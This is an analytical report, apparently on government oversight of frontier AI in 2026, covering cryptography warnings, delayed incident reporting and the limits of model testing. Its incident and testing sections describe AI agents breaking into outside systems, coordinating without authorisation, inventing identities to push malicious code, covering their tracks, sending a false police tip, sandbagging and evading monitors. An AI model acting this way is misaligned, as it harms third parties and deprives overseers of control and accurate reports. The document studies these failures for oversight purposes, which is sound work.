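Some hints favour the first, but there are also signs that any such advance is limited. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. It also suggested that larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, could serve as a stopgap. An agency that knew of a general way to break RSA would be unlikely to recommend a larger RSA key. One possibility, then, is a faster attack that works on some older methods or shorter keys.

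This is a guess based on weak hints. The methods the NSA wants removed already lacked its approval for national security systems, and the agency doesn't claim in its guidance that anyone has broken them. It might also have kept its advice general to avoid showing attackers where to look.

### The reported request to stop

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research (Lausson, 2026, *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*). Faisal adds that the NSA wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The Times relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

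If the report is right, it is the best public evidence that the NSA took the findings seriously. The agency reportedly made the request weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, so it wasn't responding to public alarm. Asking two of the country's most valuable companies to stop work is also a bigger step than telling operators to speed up work they already had to do.

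However, the request doesn't show what the NSA was worried about. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting secrets, so it could have wanted to keep a dangerous method away from criminals or to keep a useful one for itself. Officials elsewhere, including in allied governments, have reason to treat the NSA as an interested source on this subject too.

A small supervised team would also change who learns about future discoveries. The NSA would probably hear about them sooner and in more detail. Academic cryptographers, who found the limits of the lattice attack within days, might not hear about them at all.

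### The companies' endorsement and the markets

On 2 December, the same day as the agencies' statements, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own joint statement strongly supporting the government's efforts to speed up the transition (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Given the timing, officials had presumably told the companies what was coming.

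The eight companies' support adds little to the evidence about the findings. A company can support the move to post-quantum methods because of the threat from quantum computers alone, and nobody has disclosed how many of the eight had seen the findings. Several of them could gain from exaggerating the urgency, because they sell the cloud and network services through which customers will upgrade, but they also have a reason not to, because they will have to upgrade their own systems.

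Independent specialists were more struck that the NSA had spoken at all. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare". Filippo Valsorda, a developer of cryptographic software, told the Journal's reporters that it was "not business as usual". As far as anyone has reported, neither had more access to the findings than the public did, so they were judging how serious the discovery was from the agency's behaviour.

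Traders had even less information when Bitcoin fell on rumours about Anthropic, before the company had published anything. The lattice papers turned out to be almost irrelevant to Bitcoin, because its signatures use elliptic curves. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said the research posed no immediate threat to Bitcoin or Ethereum. Coinbase would lose business if people thought otherwise, but the mathematics was public and the outside reviewers supported the claim. The undisclosed findings could still pose a threat if they concern elliptic curves, and Coinbase's statement about the lattice papers doesn't address that possibility.

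The rumours show one drawback of private disclosure. Once people know that a company is privately telling the government something alarming, some will guess what it is and trade on the guess. Before the papers appeared, a prominent computer scientist warned that AI labs were withholding "bombshells" that could break encryption, according to Freedom Bunker.

### Running a model and checking a proof

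A mathematical finding is much easier for a government to check than a model's abilities. To test Mythos, UK AISI needed access from Anthropic, computers, and staff who knew how to get the best out of the model, and the result was a success rate based on ten attempts. If the model had failed all ten, it might still have succeeded with better tools. Specialists can check a proposed attack on encryption line by line. They can often try it on a small key, then estimate how much computing a full-sized key would need. They don't need to trust the company, because it couldn't have faked the finding, although it could have withheld it.

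The NSA leads the US government's work on codes and presumably has people who can do this, but neither it nor its partners have said publicly that they did. "In consultation" with the companies might mean that NSA mathematicians confirmed the result and asked its discoverers a few questions, or that the agencies accepted the companies' own estimate of how hard the attack would be to carry out. The assessment would deserve a good deal of confidence in the first case, but not much more than a press release would in the second.

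Mathematicians can establish how many steps an attack would take today, but even a perfect check can't prove how quickly other researchers will improve it. That is a risk forecast, and agencies that announce there is no "immediate" threat are partly making one.

The NSA also can't tell from one proof what else a company has found. If a developer had made three discoveries and disclosed one, the NSA could verify that one completely and still underestimate the danger. A tester who has the model can try it on new problems, as the US government apparently did when it used Mythos on its classified systems. To rule out undisclosed discoveries, the NSA would need access to the model or to the company's research records. Such access may be part of what it wanted from the small team.

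The public could check less in December than in the spring. People who doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos could look at the flaws that maintainers had fixed and at UK AISI's result. For the secret findings, they have to trust the agencies, which have published a conclusion without the evidence. Other officials may also have to trust the agencies. The Free Press Journal reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning reinforced the need for organisations with sensitive data to move faster. He may have seen the discoveries or relied on the NSA, much as California relied on Anthropic.

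There is good reason to keep such findings secret for longer than a software flaw. A company can often fix a flaw in days, but replacing an encryption method can take years, and no update will protect messages an adversary has already copied. CBS News adds that thieves might steal the findings from the labs, so they may not stay secret that long.

The companies could still make their claims easier to check later by publishing hashes of their cryptographic findings, as Anthropic did for many unfixed software flaws. Once the mathematics is safe to release, cryptographers could judge whether "no immediate and widespread threat" fairly described what the companies knew in December 2026.

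## Incidents that governments learned of late

Officials can't ask about an incident that a developer leaves out of a briefing, and sometimes the developer doesn't know about it either. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or misused several outside systems, and governments often found out weeks or months later. Enough dates are now public to separate the time each company took to notice an incident from the time it took to tell anyone.

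### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct who knew what.

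| Medicare portal | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent breaks in | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI knows | By 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September |
| Prime Minister's office knows | 19 September |
| Public knows | 23 September |
| Who found it | OpenAI, in a review of old agent runs |

OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. Its security team found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The other 29 days of delay are harder to excuse, because the team had already documented the breach.

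OpenAI then sent its email, about a "security vulnerability", to an address where members of the public report security flaws. The inbox attracted hoaxes, and staff checked it once a day. They handled the message like any other bug report, first checking whether the flaw was real. Four days after reading it, they confirmed the flaw, took the portal offline and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. They rated the impact as "low". Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had involved it and suggested doing so, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

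Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. He was clearly right about the timing and where the report was sent. Sam Altman conceded to the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here". The complaint about completeness is weaker, because OpenAI's email described how the model got in, which kinds of file it had read and a test file it had written, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

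After receiving the email, officials told their minister on 18 September that there was no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, closely following OpenAI's wording. They also said there was no evidence of access to "data", although OpenAI had said that the model read internal program files. The agency's cybersecurity team was still going through its logs to see whether the agent had done anything OpenAI hadn't mentioned. As with California's bulletin on Mythos, officials were adopting a developer's account of its own conduct as the government's assessment before anyone had finished checking it.

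Officials were also slow to tell the public. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), eight days after his government had confirmed the flaw and closed the portal. He complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). His complaint is fair, but the government itself took nine days to get the news from a public inbox to his office.

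### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July during a test of their hacking skills.

| Hugging Face | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents attack | 11–13 July |
| Hugging Face tells the public about an attack | 16 July |
| OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July |
| OpenAI tells the public | 21 July |
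| US officials know who was responsible | Unclear |
| Who found it | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, and from Fortune's coverage. They show a problem that candour could not have solved. An official who asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked anyone could have received a sincere "no", because the company still didn't know it had caused the damage, even though the victim had already gone public.

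OpenAI published within a day of finding out. That was much faster than in the Medicare case, but OpenAI had less to gain from waiting because people were already looking for the attacker.

OpenAI's first account left out a good deal. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) summarised it in July, an AI agent had escaped from a test and spent five days breaking into outside computers, apparently to find the answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

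A government would probably respond differently to the two accounts. Officials could treat one agent cheating on a test as a flaw the company can fix, but if hundreds of agents organised themselves without permission, officials would have reason to ask about every other test in which many agents run at once.

It is less clear how much of this METR established alone. OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, and Fortune reports that the accounts released that day agreed on roughly 700 of 1,200 agents. METR's main contribution may therefore have been an independent reading of the agents' behaviour and motives. METR also depended on OpenAI for its evidence. Hugging Face could examine what had reached its own servers, but the agents' reasoning was presumably in OpenAI's records. METR could use those records to check OpenAI's account of this attack, but would have needed a much wider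 search to rule out others.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for what happened next.

| Anthropic's break-ins | 2026 |
|---|---|
| First three incidents | From April |
| Anthropic starts to look | 23 July |
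| Anthropic knows | 24 July |
| Anthropic notifies the victims | 27 July |
| Public knows | 30 July |
| Governments know | Unclear |
| Who found them | Anthropic |

In each case, Anthropic had told a model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test's setup gave it access, and it broke into a real organisation. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Without the search, neither they nor any government would have been likely to find out.

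Anthropic acted quickly once it knew, but part of what it published turned out to be wrong. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found no other case as serious.

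Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. An official who had read only the July account would have thought the solution was to configure tests properly, but the later account also points to a problem in training.

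Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was preparing records for somebody else, so outside scrutiny had already helped before METR began its investigation. Their agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR needs, but the agreement allows Anthropic to refuse an extension.

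### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic next widened its search to less serious cases and found that its models had been using live government websites. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form when the copy failed to load. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police.

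| | State Department | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Model submits forms | One visa application in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Anthropic knows | Late September | 28 September |
| Anthropic tells the agency | 8 October | 7 October |
| Public knows | 9 October | 9 October |
| Who found it | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The State Department's dates come from Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports the White House's statement that Anthropic made the discoveries in late September. The Philadelphia dates come from the police, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 applications in August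 2025, which would make that delay more than a year, but the other accounts don't support this.

The harm was small. The department processed none of the applications because they were incomplete, and a spam filter caught the murder tip before any investigator saw it. The police still called the delay "unacceptable". According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, they objected to receiving a made-up statement that appeared to come from someone who knew about a killing.

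Anthropic said in its defence that it briefed officials once its reviews were complete. It found the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, so Amodei may not have known about it when he met Trump late that month, which weakens the charge that the company was "hiding the ball" at that meeting. A stronger complaint is that the police did not hear about the tip for another nine days, although it involved only a single web form.

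Organizations other than the developers noticed some of these incidents. OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents used the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites in unintended ways. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Transluce, an outside lab, recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. UK AISI also reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so a government body presumably knew about it at least as early as the developer.

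### Why the reports came late

| Incident | Time before the developer knew | Time from knowing to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | About 55 days | About 29 days |
| Hugging Face | 7–9 days | At most a day |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | 3–4 months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |

In every case, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Slow detection is therefore the best-supported explanation for why governments learned late, but it does little to excuse the developers. Anthropic needed one day to find three break-ins, the oldest of which had been in its records since at least April. It had not found them sooner because it had not looked for them. The company acknowledged that watching the tests as they ran, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly, would have helped.

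Detection may also be getting harder. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitoring tools on the earlier incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company says its live blocking monitors do catch such behaviour reliably.

The need to investigate explains some of the delay that followed. Anthropic's July account shows the risk of publishing early, since the number of incidents and the reasons given for the models' behaviour later changed. But a victim doesn't need to know why a model did something before it can close a hole or check its logs. Anthropic told three companies about serious break-ins within three days, over a weekend, so it could surely have told the police about a false tip in fewer than nine days. It was reviewing many minor cases at the time, and waiting to report them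 together was convenient for the company.

OpenAI published its reporting rules on 16 September, alongside reports of six other incidents. The rules allow slower publication when a case affects an outside party, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this is why the Medicare breach was not among those reports. That would reasonably explain the public silence, since describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but it doesn't explain why Services Australia did not get an email until September.

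There is much less evidence that legal caution delayed reports, and none of the published accounts shows a lawyer holding one back. Companies did have reason to be cautious. Australia's review was due to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, though officials thought this unlikely. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that Pennsylvania makes it an offence for "a person" to knowingly give the police false information. A lawyer might want to consider how that applies to a model before the company put anything in writing.

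Self-protection is the hardest motive to judge. Both companies had investors to think about, and OpenAI's choice of inbox looks bad because its staff in Australia could have phoned instead. But security researchers routinely report flaws to addresses like that one, so the team may have been following its usual practice. It also counts in the companies' favour that they told victims who had noticed nothing, since they could have said nothing about the Medicare breach and Anthropic's first three break-ins.

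These cases can't show how common such hiding is, because they are on record only because somebody disclosed them.

### What the White House now demands

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the government websites, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the administration was imposing a reporting requirement on AI companies. The requirement came in a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had set up five days earlier. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group with Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

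According to RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, companies must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, repair any harm and prevent it from happening again. They must also cooperate with the organisations affected and with federal and state law enforcement. The task force called this a national security obligation and "not optional".

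Clayton also asked Anthropic to be fully open with the public, which may conflict with what victims want. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic did not name the affected organisations because some of them had asked it not to.

The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. As reported, it also didn't define an incident or set a deadline in hours or days, as some laws do. Days before it appeared, Senator Warner had complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody knew what authority Clayton's new role would carry. Trump had said the government could deal with bad behaviour through the existing criminal and civil courts.

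For now, this is a demand from powerful officials, not a new legal duty. Companies may comply anyway, because one of the group's leaders runs the agency already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the June export controls showed how quickly the government can take a model off the market.

The group held its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. It put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), a White House account of the meeting mentioned no new laws or rules. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, but *The Incident Report Is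 Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that these are voluntary.

A single, monitored reporting channel would fix one of the things that went wrong in Australia. Immediate reporting would also have eliminated most of the nine-day delay for Philadelphia's police, but not the 72 days before that, when the company hadn't yet noticed the incident. Requiring immediate reporting could even slow detection, since a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to search less. Officials could reduce that risk by also asking developers how often they search their test records and when they last did.

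## What government testing can confirm

Governments can learn about a model by testing it, without waiting for its developer to search old records. CAISI and UK AISI both carry out pre-deployment testing, which lets them observe a model's behaviour directly before its release. But the developer supplies the model and controls much of what the testers need to test it well, so it can influence the result without telling them anything false.

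### From the model's arrival to the published result

The developer chooses which version of a model to hand over, and it may be an early one. AISI, for example, tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If later training makes a model better at hacking, the test will understate the danger, but the company can still truthfully say that a government tested the model. A company can also point to the version tested when the results are bad. When AISI published alarming findings about GPT-6.2 Astra in December, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

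Testers need to know which safeguards are on. Developers usually release a model with classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and they also train the model to refuse some requests. Testing with the classifiers on shows what an ordinary user could get, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who got round them. Both tests are useful because safeguards fail. AISI's red team, whose job is to attack models, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A developer could switch off the classifiers as agreed but leave the trained refusals in place, and testers who didn't read the answers closely might then record a refusal as an inability.

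Time also limits what testing can confirm, because Trump's June order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days and some tests are slow. AISI's hardest hacking test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours. A dozen attempts of that length would take about three weeks if run one after another. Testers can run several at once if the developer lets them use the model that heavily. A company can therefore leave testers with less evidence, without concealing anything, by delivering its model late or limiting how much they can run it.

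Testers also have to use tools, prompts and computing time to bring out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Computing time is often counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 50 million tokens, it would have recorded at least half of them as failures. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast the most advanced ones seem to be improving. The developer's engineers probably know which tools and instructions suit their model best, but they could answer every question honestly without mentioning one that would have raised the score.

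AISI writes many of its own tasks, which stops a developer from picking easy ones. It spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped with the work, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. New tasks also reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but that the company was concerned about this risk and built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. A company could publish only the perfect score without saying anything false. Because testing is voluntary, a developer can also agree to tests of hacking and decline tests of something else.

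AISI's red team shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. This is useful because a company can fix a vulnerability before attackers hear of it and may notice a mistake in the test. But it also gives the company time to fix the particular weakness that testers found, argue for more caveats and prepare its own account. On 28 September, AISI published a post about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulation. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* had mentioned the government's finding more than three weeks earlier in its summary of OpenAI's release, so the public apparently first heard about it from OpenAI.

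Finally, someone decides which test results to publish and when. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, though the Prime Minister saw them before they were published. If a government publishes nothing, a developer can announce that officials tested its model and leave out what they found.

### What a success or a failure shows

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. Their test detects the ability in 60% of the models that have it, and a model that lacks it never passes. A pass would prove that the model has the ability, but a failure would lower the estimate only to about 29%, because the test misses many capable models. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 95%, a failure would lower the estimate to about 5%. A failure is therefore stronger evidence that a model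 lacks the ability when testers have more time, tools and computing power.

Zero Energy gave clear evidence of what two models could do. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but this is weaker evidence of its limits, since it might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget. AISI describes even the Astra results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass.

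The results also support OpenAI's earlier claim, in *Path to Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better than Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws. An independent tester tried both models on the same network, and only Astra got through.

Even so, the test did not show that the models could break into a real company from outside. A setup error by AISI let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports AISI's acknowledgement that the models had begun from "a position of assumed compromise". The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an attack and respond, and one standard Windows defence was off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh warning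 against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and his agency told organisations to consider cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier out of date. That advice seems right, because a company can see that an assessment made before these models is too old without knowing exactly how good they are.

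A model can also pass a test by cheating, and AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a loophole may not have shown the ability the testers wanted to measure, so they have to read the record of what it did before they count a success.

Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. It might do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. Either would make it seem safer than it is, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result. But a test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack targets that it would leave alone if it thought they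 were real.

Running a test a thousand times reduces the effect of luck, but if the model recognises the test every time, all thousand results will be misleading in the same way. The clues that reveal a test are also hard to remove. In an experiment that AISI described in April, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, some of its research history and the identity of a human operator, despite some countermeasures.

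Testers could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour among real users, but the developer holds those records, and there may be few of them before a release. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, though this may be becoming less reliable. Futurum Group reports that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol, which leaves monitors less to check. Under adversarial testing, Astra could also deliberately underperform without alerting monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI disclosed both problems.

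### The July test that reached real people

AISI made one of its most important discoveries by accident in July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 occasions, in 10 of the runs, when agents went outside the test and took unauthorised action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in the same run.

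In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

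Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, involved such actions. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and the agents that reused its accounts were not acting independently.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. In others, the agent had everything it needed to complete the task and went beyond it anyway. AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had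 made much the same mistake as the developers, though it noticed in days and they had taken weeks or months.

OpenAI agrees with AISI about Sol's two actions and about the gap in the instructions. At the end of July, Anthropic blamed the break-ins during its own tests mainly on a setup error that had given its models internet access. That error doesn't explain the similar behaviour in AISI's test, where the agents had internet access by design. An official with both accounts in July would have had reason to question Anthropic's two months before the company revised it. But AISI is still unsure whether or when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

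### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of "better aligned"

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the classifiers off, in a simulation that put no real systems at risk. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

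OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* might have led readers to expect the opposite. It describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that its behaviour is closer to what people intend, and as better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based this partly on a simulation of its own staff's coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts.

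| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 coding tasks | 34 | 73 |
| AISI: runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

OpenAI found that Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol, while AISI found that it completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often. Both findings can be accurate, because few ordinary coding tasks give a model any reason to attack an outsider, whereas AISI was looking for such attacks in a hacking test. Some of the increase may reflect Astra's greater ability, since completing an attack takes skill. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found a higher rate of unauthorised activity in general, including steps that take little skill, such as inventing an identity.

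Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that scored models on whether they asked first would have made Astra look the safest of the three.

When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. AISI names Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limit on its results, so 29.2% is not a reliable estimate of the real-world rate. The finding still shows that OpenAI's description was too broad. Astra stayed within its limits better in the settings OpenAI had measured, but much worse in one that matters to governments. An official could have learned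 this only from a tester who chose different tasks from OpenAI's.

AISI says its results suggest that information from earlier incidents is valuable for designing tests. It adds that testers must also find kinds of failure not seen in earlier models, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

### CAISI's money, leadership and silence

CAISI has much less capacity for such work, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. Skilled people, who have to spend months building a test and then read what the models did, probably cost more than running the models. At the median cost, a dozen attempts at Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000. Even AISI is under strain, and several of its staff have reportedly taken time off with stress.

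CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the administration hired a former Anthropic researcher as director, then forced him out within days. Some officials thought the White House's quarrel with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has run both since.

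In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put Trump's executive order into effect. CAISI kept testing privately. The White House said in early August that the framework under the order was ready, but in November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. In at least one exception, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI in July of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported that the model trailed the leading closed American ones. One case proves little, but the government had an obvious reason to be comfortable with a finding that American models were ahead.

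In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting to a White House office that former officials described in November may be part of the same change.

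Critics worry in particular that someone could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. One reply is that closeness to the president may bring CAISI more influence and money. This has some force, because a careful assessment is of little use if nobody with power reads it. But it would be more convincing if CAISI were still publishing, because outsiders could then compare its findings with other evidence and might notice if someone had softened them.

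CAISI already had competing aims before these changes. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports that when the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025, it made the agency the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The department also asked CAISI to help guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An agency with those duties may find it awkward to publish evidence that foreign regulators could use against an American model.

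OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the agency more money and support. Developers may prefer a familiar civilian agency to security officials who could slow their releases, so the request could be self-interested, though it could also be good advice.

### The request to let US agencies go first

A second government that tests the same models and publishes its results provides some check on CAISI. In September 2026, the White House made that check harder to carry out. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), in the London newspaper City AM, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The story seems to have started with Politico. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*,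 a Bloomberg report, credits Politico and adds that a British official confirmed the account.

A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies. This is reasonable, because if a new model can find flaws in American government networks, officials would want to fix them before more people have access to it, even in a friendly country.

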